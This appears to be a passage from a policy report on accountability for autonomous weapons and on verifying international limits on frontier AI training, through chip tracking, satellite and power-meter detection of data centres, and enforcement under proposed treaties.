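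A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a program selected the target. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) bases this on Article 4 of the UN's articles on state responsibility, which treats the conduct of a state's organ as the conduct of the state. Investigators can therefore hold a state responsible without establishing how the weapon selected its target.

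Convicting a commander is much harder. In 2004 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough to convict. The International Criminal Court's statute is broader, covering military commanders who "should have known" that their forces were committing crimes. Even so, an autonomous weapon may act so fast that its commander has no warning of the harm.

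Governments have discussed special rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

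Countries at UN talks agreed to "develop" a pact on "killer robots" rather than negotiate a treaty, because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations. The decision adds no prohibition that an investigator could apply today.

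### Defining a violation

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. This definition covers some old weapons. The Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours until it detects an air defence system's radar, then dives onto it. Critics point out that the definition would also cover landmines.

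The table in the UN report that lists the Kargu-2 also lists a Harpy in Libya, identified 51 days earlier. Under a broad definition of autonomous weapons, the better-known Kargu-2 was therefore not the first candidate in the table. The Harpy attracted little attention, perhaps because it detects radar signals and does not use AI to recognise people.

The table below applies three rules to three invented attacks. The third rule is one that the ICRC has proposed.

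| Rule | Kargu-2 picks out soldiers by itself | Harpy picks out a military radar | Officer approves a name from Lavender after 20 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present law | Lawful unless, for example, the soldiers were surrendering | Normally lawful | Unlawful if the officer failed to take feasible precautions |
| Ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person | Violation | Violation | No violation |
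| Ban on autonomous attacks against people | Violation | No violation | No violation |

Without an agreed definition of what is banned, inspectors could agree on every fact of an attack and still disagree about whether it broke the rules. They also need the definition before they start, because it tells them what to look for. Under a ban on autonomous attacks against people, they would have to show that the target was a person and that nobody had chosen that person. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. To enforce that ban, inspectors would need the manufacturer's test results more than the weapon's wreckage.

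Neither ban would cover the officer who approves a name from Lavender, because a person formally makes the decision. A state could therefore avoid either ban by keeping an operator who approves everything. A rule could instead require a meaningful check, but whoever drafts it would have to specify how long or thorough the check must be, and investigators would need to measure it.

### Logs, notification and separate findings

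Two related papers from 2026 on autonomous cyber weapons suggest how to create evidence before anyone makes an accusation. Their ideas could also apply to drones.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control over a weapon from 0 to 1. The score combines how well the user understands the weapon and can predict, stop and later audit it, and how much time they have to intervene. The audit part is 0 if no log of the weapon's actions survives, and 1 if the user keeps a log that a body outside the unit can review. They also propose that states deposit legal reviews of such weapons with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon becoming operational.

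Logs count for only a tenth of the total, so a weapon with perfect marks for everything else and no log would score 0.90, above the pass mark of 0.875 that the paper calculates for one type of mixed target. This weapon would still fail the separate check that the paper requires on each part. The paper's scoring is harder to defend, because it awards 0.70 for auditability to Volt Typhoon, a secret hacking campaign that the United States attributes to China, despite a stated policy of giving low marks where public information is missing.

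A log also needs protection against later changes. Soon after each operation, the user could compute hashes (short strings of characters derived from files) for the log and the weapon's software, and deposit them with an outside body. Any change to a file would produce a different hash, so investigators could later tell whether they had received the original. The outside body would not learn what the files contained. But a hash cannot show that the log was truthful or complete when the hash was computed, and a state could leave an attack out of the log.

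Notification would make such omissions riskier. Malik and colleagues propose that a government tell a parliamentary committee with access to secrets within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would cover the intended targets, the foreseeable side effects and whether anyone had assessed proportionality. The committee could then question the responsible staff in private. The theory is that several people find it harder to keep up a false story than to write a false summary, though Malik and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no direct test of this.

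They also want separate findings on whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, so that a strong answer to one question doesn't hide a weak answer to another. Applying this separation to Libya and Gaza shows how uneven the public evidence is. The last row was added because none of the three findings covers whether a person or the software made the choice.

| Question | Kargu-2 in Libya | Lavender in Gaza |
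| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose system was it? | Turkish-made; the UN panel blamed Turkey for the transfer | The Israeli army's, by its own account |
| Who deployed it? | Forces on the Tripoli government's side; unit not named | Israeli officers, according to anonymous sources |
| Who commanded the deployment? | Unknown | Not named; sources describe a general approval |
| What did the software decide? | Disputed | Disputed |

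The test for the second question is too strict because it requires a documented record of the authorisation, which only the accused state is likely to have. Under this test, deployment of the destructive NotPetya software counts as undocumented, even though American prosecutors have charged six Russian officers over it. The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force without a written order as evidence, by combining flight records, bomb fragments and witness accounts. Investigators of a drone attack should be able to do the same.

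### Secrecy and control of the records

Governments have a good reason to keep targeting logs secret. An enemy who learns what a drone's software looks for can disguise vehicles or build decoys, and a list of suspects may expose the informants who supplied the names. Malik and colleagues reply that their notice would contain only conclusions, not the underlying evidence. That protects secrets, but unless the committee's private questioning works, it has to rely on the government's word.

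Existing law is a further obstacle. One paper compared oversight committees in six democracies and found that the American congressional intelligence committees are the only ones that might lawfully receive such a notice today. Britain's committee is not allowed to examine ongoing operations, and Australia's is not allowed to review particular operations at all. The paper favours Canada's rule, under which a minister who blocks a review must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends.

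The plan also depends on the government's honesty. If the duty began only when officials had formally recorded who was in command, they could avoid it by never making the record. Under the paper's proposal, the duty would therefore begin at the authorisation. But a domestic committee is little help to a foreign victim, and China has no comparable committee. No parliament oversees armed groups, which the UN human rights office fears could acquire such weapons.

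An international instrument could make refusal to cooperate with investigators a violation in itself. The UN panel on Libya similarly found Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in breach of a Security Council resolution that required cooperation, because they had not answered its questions about arms supplies or had not given enough detail. If states had to keep logs and produce them after a credible allegation, investigators could report a missing log within weeks, even if they never learned what the software had done.

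A state that had carried out an unlawful attack might still prefer to admit losing the log, so the penalty for a lost log would have to be close to the penalty for the attack. Governments would also first have to accept a duty to disclose their logs. The talks in Geneva proceed by consensus, so any country that wants to keep its records secret can block such a rule.

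## Detecting undeclared AI development and responding to it

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building and as much electricity as a town. This gives outsiders much more to look for than the record of a drone attack, which an army can keep on a single computer. The rules and checks for such training are still only proposals, although researchers have tested a few of the methods.

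### Why the proposals focus on chips

Training adjusts a model's parameters until it performs well. Developers measure the scale of training in operations, the arithmetic steps that the chips carry out. Most proposals limit the number of operations used to train a model rather than what it can do, because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone can build it safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also require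 owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

AI chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares control of chips to the Chemical Weapons Convention's control of ingredients. It also notes that, unlike nuclear material, chips don't give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, so inspectors have to rely on records of where each chip went.

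Better algorithms can also make AI more capable without more chips, so the MIRI draft restricts some research. These restrictions are harder to check, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, and treats finding secret projects as a separate task from monitoring declared laboratories.

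### Counting chips

Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

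Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A search of public sources has so far traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific data centres, although it left out smaller sites.

Smuggling is a practical test of how well outsiders can track chips. The United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world total.

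Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. The true total would be about 375,000 if they had uncovered 80 per cent of the smuggling, and about 3 million if they had uncovered only 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers any share between those two plausible. It also discounts for false allegations, and narrows the range of totals with a second estimate based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells.

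In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. Shipments of one advanced chip began in April 2025 and the indictment was public by 29 April 2026, so the public learned of the shipments within about 13 months. The US Commerce Department knew something earlier, because it had halted shipments to the buyer long before the indictment.

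A treaty would probably make chips easier to track, since inspectors could record each one as it left the factory. China does not currently forbid the sale of chips that the United States has banned from export, and a treaty could require it to help. But if a government runs the secret project, the officials responsible for helping the inspectors might be the ones hiding the chips.

### Finding buildings

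A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would stand out in a satellite image. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings.

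| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | about 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | about 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | about 4 months |

The times are scaled from Scher and colleagues' calculation that 16 H100s would take two years. They are slightly too short for the larger sites, because big clusters waste some of their capacity.

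Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. The figure is based on a single public test, in which an image-recognition program found every site above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If a government conceals its data centres, nobody can rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest of these would be difficult to hide.

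The MIRI draft therefore bans training runs that could be done in buildings too small for satellites to identify. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to exceed that limit, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would need a much larger site. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but it allows far more powerful models.

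Electricity records can narrow the search if the power company cooperates, because data centres use nearly the same amount of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent data centres would produce at most about 13 false leads among those above 10 megawatts, and 100 to 300 among those above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit 13 sites fairly quickly, but 300 would require a large inspection programme. Many other businesses also use 0.1 megawatts.

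### Informants and inspectors

People who work on a secret project can reveal what satellites miss. The MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers and provide for interviews with researchers. Some proposals would also track where leading researchers work, so that inspectors could ask why several had left for jobs they could not explain. However, smaller sites have fewer employees who could become informants.

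IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing in other countries without those countries' cooperation. One method may detect a project that another misses. If five independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of finding a site, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one would find it (1 − 0.7^5). In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government that silences its staff will probably also falsify its purchase records.

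MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that combining several methods would make it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a training run by spreading it across many sites. This may be right for a company or a criminal group, which has to hide from its own government. It is less convincing for a state that controls its own police and power companies.

The draft also allows challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the approval rules may be weaker. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves the inspections and needs consensus for any "proactive" decision. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either country could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no country can block an inspection alone.

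### Checking what declared chips are running

The operator of a declared data centre could train a forbidden model while reporting only inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for such training with an electricity meter that the operator does not control. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

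The rhythm can drift as chips overheat or slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues divide a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency. Their program then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slightly from one piece to the next. In simulations it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs by operators who were not hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler fixed-frequency test found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 59 per cent when the rhythm drifted a little.

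A 1 per cent false-alarm rate would cause trouble in daily use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive periods. For each one they calculate p, the chance that an innocent data centre would score at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier:

multiplier = 1 / (2 × √p)

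The alarm sounds when the running product of the multipliers passes 1,000. A period with a p of 0.01 has a multiplier of 5, so five such periods in a row, or 25 minutes, are enough to set it off (5^5 is 3,125). An ordinary period with a p of 0.5 has a multiplier of about 0.7, which lowers the product. This method limits false alarms to about one innocent data centre in a thousand, however long the inspectors watch.

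They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the program still detected at least 95 per cent of runs. The table shows how quickly it detected simulated runs that used the strongest setting from these tests, and runs that used a further variation that hid training even better.

| Time watched | Runs caught, strongest setting | Runs caught, further variation |
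| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |
| Extra computing needed for the same result | 267% | 93% |

About one run in eight using the further variation would probably escape this test however long the inspectors watched. But hiding a run this way would nearly double the computing required, so a 100-day run would take 193 days, which would leave more time to detect it by other methods.

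These detection times are promising but not yet proven, because the power readings came from a computer model and the figure for the extra cost came from training a very small AI model. Large batches of ordinary inference and a chip's own power controls can also produce a steady rhythm, so inspectors would need to investigate an alarm before they accused anyone. The meter can only help at a site that inspectors already know about.

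Chips could eventually record their own activity, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to make this secure against a determined government. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors with continuing access to the chips. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, they could have them switched off.

### The secret project in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. The group also modelled how much either side could hide.

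It estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 per cent range, so there is about a one-in-ten chance that the share would be higher. The estimate assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States carries out the agreed checks competently. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, puts the share of chips that investigators could trace at 98.5 per cent in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

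One branch of the scenario gives the secret project 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has 200 million:

500,000 / 200,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

The group's median estimate of what China could divert is higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.75 per cent of the world's 200 million. The estimate does not allow for the chance that someone discovers the project later. About half of the world total would be used for AI research, so in this branch the open research effort would have 200 times as much computing power as the secret one.

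The group therefore expects the secret project to make slow progress. It calculates that, with a hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips, the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly design better successors) and gain a decisive advantage over other countries. The project could still train military AI before then.

A quarter of one per cent, or 500,000 H100-equivalents, is about three-quarters of what Epoch AI estimates that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. In principle it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 34 minutes. It is also five times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider difficult to conceal. The forecasters are very confident that there would be no secret project by 2040 in their scenario, because of better technology such as lie detectors. Without that technology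 they are less sure, but they still think other countries would very probably detect a project of this size.

Nobody has run a verification system like the one in Plan A, so its estimates rest largely on judgement. Smugglers had brought about 3 per cent of the world's computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice Plan A's upper estimate of 1.4 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the chips went to many buyers and American officials could not inspect Chinese data centres. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that the upper limit is as low as Plan A estimates.

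Readers of the scenario disagree about how much danger more efficient algorithms pose. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader predicted that researchers would find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on giant data centres would then achieve little. Another reader thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Plan A would hold back algorithmic progress and let AI advance mainly through added computing power, since a secret project can copy a new idea much more easily than it can obtain another 100,000 chips. However, it does not restrict publication and requires AI research to be public.

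A third reader was less worried about secret projects and put the chance that spies would expose one at over 70 per cent. He also thought that most of the chips would break after about five years of use and that the project would struggle to replace them. But he was assuming a stricter agreement, under which governments would destroy the factories that make advanced chips. One of the forecasters replied that 100,000 hidden chips might matter more in that world, because nobody else would have advanced AI to counter the project. That is a good reason to judge a hidden project by its share of the world's computing power as well as its size.

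### Discovery times and the pace of AI

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If a model needs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today, an equally capable one would need about 33,000 next year, 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Soon after the second year, the cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Newer chips also fit more computing power into the same building.

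Progress is sometimes sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A similar advance could make an agreement's size limits obsolete with little warning.

Whether inspectors find a secret project in time depends mostly on how long the project still needs. If the 70 per cent chance of exposure applies to a ten-year period, and the yearly chance is constant, as assumed earlier for weapons programmes, the chance of discovery is about 11 per cent a year. If the project needs ten years and other countries need one year to respond, there are nine years in which to find it and a 66 per cent chance of doing so. If a better algorithm cuts the time the project needs to two years, there is one year in which to find it and the chance falls to 11 per cent.

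Delays in known cases suggest that one year would often not be enough time to detect undeclared AI development. The Supermicro shipments took up to 13 months to become public, and the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for more than 15 months. Some secret weapons programmes lasted much longer. Only power metering works within hours, and it requires access to the building.

An AI agreement could set timeliness goals for detecting missing clusters, as nuclear inspections do for missing material. The MIRI draft instead requires countries to register their clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. A stolen cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a forbidden training run in 12 days, so the updates alone would come far too late. On-site inspectors would have to notice the missing chips within days.

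### What should follow detection

Koopmanschap and Barten address detection but leave the response to other researchers. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a government that discovers a forbidden training run must report it and halt it if it is still under way. The run may resume only if the treaty's technical body approves. If a country refuses to comply, other countries begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and may then take other measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

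The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is meant to create superintelligence, so investigators need not prove the developer's intent, only that the work took place. But a steady pattern of power use or a few missing chips would not be enough to prove this. The American strike on a Sudanese factory in 1998 shows the danger of using force on such thin evidence.

Inspectors have a milder option at declared sites, where the power to a whole building can be cut from one place and restored if the suspicion proves wrong. At a secret site, this would require the government's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think other countries could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to its surroundings, but this assessment doesn't account for the risk of war if the data centre belongs to a nuclear-armed state.

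That danger is greatest when the suspect is the United States or China, the two countries that would jointly run the agreement. Either could veto the technical body's decisions and block collective measures against itself, as Russia blocked measures against Syria at the Security Council. The draft partly addresses this by letting each country gather evidence and respond on its own. In Syria, too, the fastest responses came from states acting alone. Penalties would be more credible against a smaller country that both powers wanted to stop.

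Stopping a training run may also come too late. Article IV of the draft, which covers training, does not require a violator to delete what it has already trained, and a finished model is easy to copy. Scher and colleagues warn that if anyone trains a dangerous model, governments will have to control how people run it as well as who may train the next one. They also acknowledge that leaders who suspect a secret project may be tempted to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves, which could start the race the treaty was meant to prevent.

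Plan A builds part of the penalty into the deal by placing each side's newest data centres where the other can reach them. A government that broke the agreement could expect to lose computing power worth far more than what it had hidden. If the other government is willing to act, this answers Iklé's worry that a violator might put up with the response. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see what chips are doing but has no real procedures for making decisions.

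Even clear evidence may not persuade leaders who have reasons to ignore it. Chips could seem to be missing because of a clerical error, and a suspicious power reading could come from a faulty meter. A president who negotiated the agreement may prefer such explanations to admitting that it has failed.

One reader in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined how this might happen with AI. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and American regulators are slow to ask questions. By the time they make progress, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so no government thinks the missing details are worth a diplomatic dispute. The scenario is plausible because the violation goes unanswered even though each official makes a reasonable decision.

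Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on automatic measures beforehand. For example, if a country could not account for 10,000 H100-equivalents within 30 days, inspectors could switch off ten times as many of its declared chips until it found the missing ones. The country would lose more than it could gain by hiding the chips, and an honest mistake would cause no permanent damage. The country could still refuse the inspectors, but this would be much harder to explain away than a gap in its records.
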